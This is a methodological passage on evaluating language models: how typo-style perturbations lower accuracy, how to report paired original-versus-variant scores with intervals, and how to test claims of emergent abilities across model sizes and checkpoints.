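Yu and colleagues made a lightly altered version of each question, then added more errors to it to make a heavily altered one, so every level contains the same questions. All six models they tested became less accurate at each level, but lost at most 1.8 points even at the higher one, where the errors affected 5–10% of the words.

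Accuracy can fall much further at higher error rates and on other tasks. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, average accuracy on GSM8K school problems fell from 62% to 19% as the rate of keyboard errors rose from 5% to 30%. A team that tested only one error rate could have described the same models as fairly robust or very fragile, depending on the rate. Added filler words had little effect on average accuracy across tasks.

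### Reporting the result

The team should report the ID and OOD scores side by side, because neither a score of 75% nor a drop of 10 points is enough on its own to judge robustness. The main results for the worked case would fit in a small table.

| | Originals | Variants | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy, 200 pairs | 85% | 75% | 10 points (4 to 16) |
| People's accuracy | 94% | 90% | 4 points (−1 to 9) |
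| Model's refusals | 0 | 8 | |

The report should also give the numbers of problems lost and gained, the number of templates, and the results for every shift on the list, including those that had no effect. Other researchers can repeat the test only if they know the model version, the provider, the date, the prompt, the harness, the reasoning effort, the output limit and the number of answers per question. The team should keep the full transcripts in case someone later finds a fault in the scoring.

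### Testing a claim of emergence

Testing whether an ability is emergent requires a series of models. The team should first decide whether "emergent" means that the ability is new, that it rises sharply or that nobody could have forecast the rise. Open model families with published checkpoints, such as Pythia, let the team test each of these on a modest budget. The models should share the same training data and tokeniser, so that size is the main difference. Checkpoints from one run can show when an ability appears during training, but not whether larger models acquire it more readily.

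Testing five or more model sizes, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, makes it less likely that a wide gap in size between two models will look like a jump in ability. If several seeds are available, the team should plot each run separately, because an average can hide a split between successful and failed runs. With one run per size, the error bars reflect only the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers, not the differences between training runs.

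The team should score the same outputs by exact match and by a continuous metric, and compare both scores with those from guessing. It also needs enough attempts to detect rare successes. If a small model fails all 100 problems, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its success rate were known to be zero. The Wilson interval instead runs from 0 to 3.7%. After 3,000 failures and no successes, its upper limit would be only 0.13%, which is much better evidence that the ability is absent.

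Before testing the largest model, the team should forecast its performance from the smaller models' results using at least two methods, and record each method and its predicted range. The choice of method can determine whether a rise in performance looks predictable or surprising.

Finally, the team should test models of every size on OOD variants. It should compare the variant scores across sizes, not just the drops from the original scores, because a model that solves 5% of the originals can't drop by more than 5 percentage points.

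### What one finished model cannot show

An outsider with access to a single commercial model can carry out the paired test but not the emergence test, which needs smaller models trained in the same way to show when the ability appeared and whether it rose sharply. Without other training runs, the outsider can't tell whether the result is typical of the training method or specific to one seed. The outsider also can't rule out that the developer trained on similar variants, or that a model that failed would have succeeded with another prompt or harness.

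Comparisons over time are uncertain because a provider may change the model or its settings without changing the model's name. The team can guard against this by mixing originals and variants in random order and running a small fixed set of problems at the start and end of the test. If the score on that set changes clearly, results from different days are not comparable.
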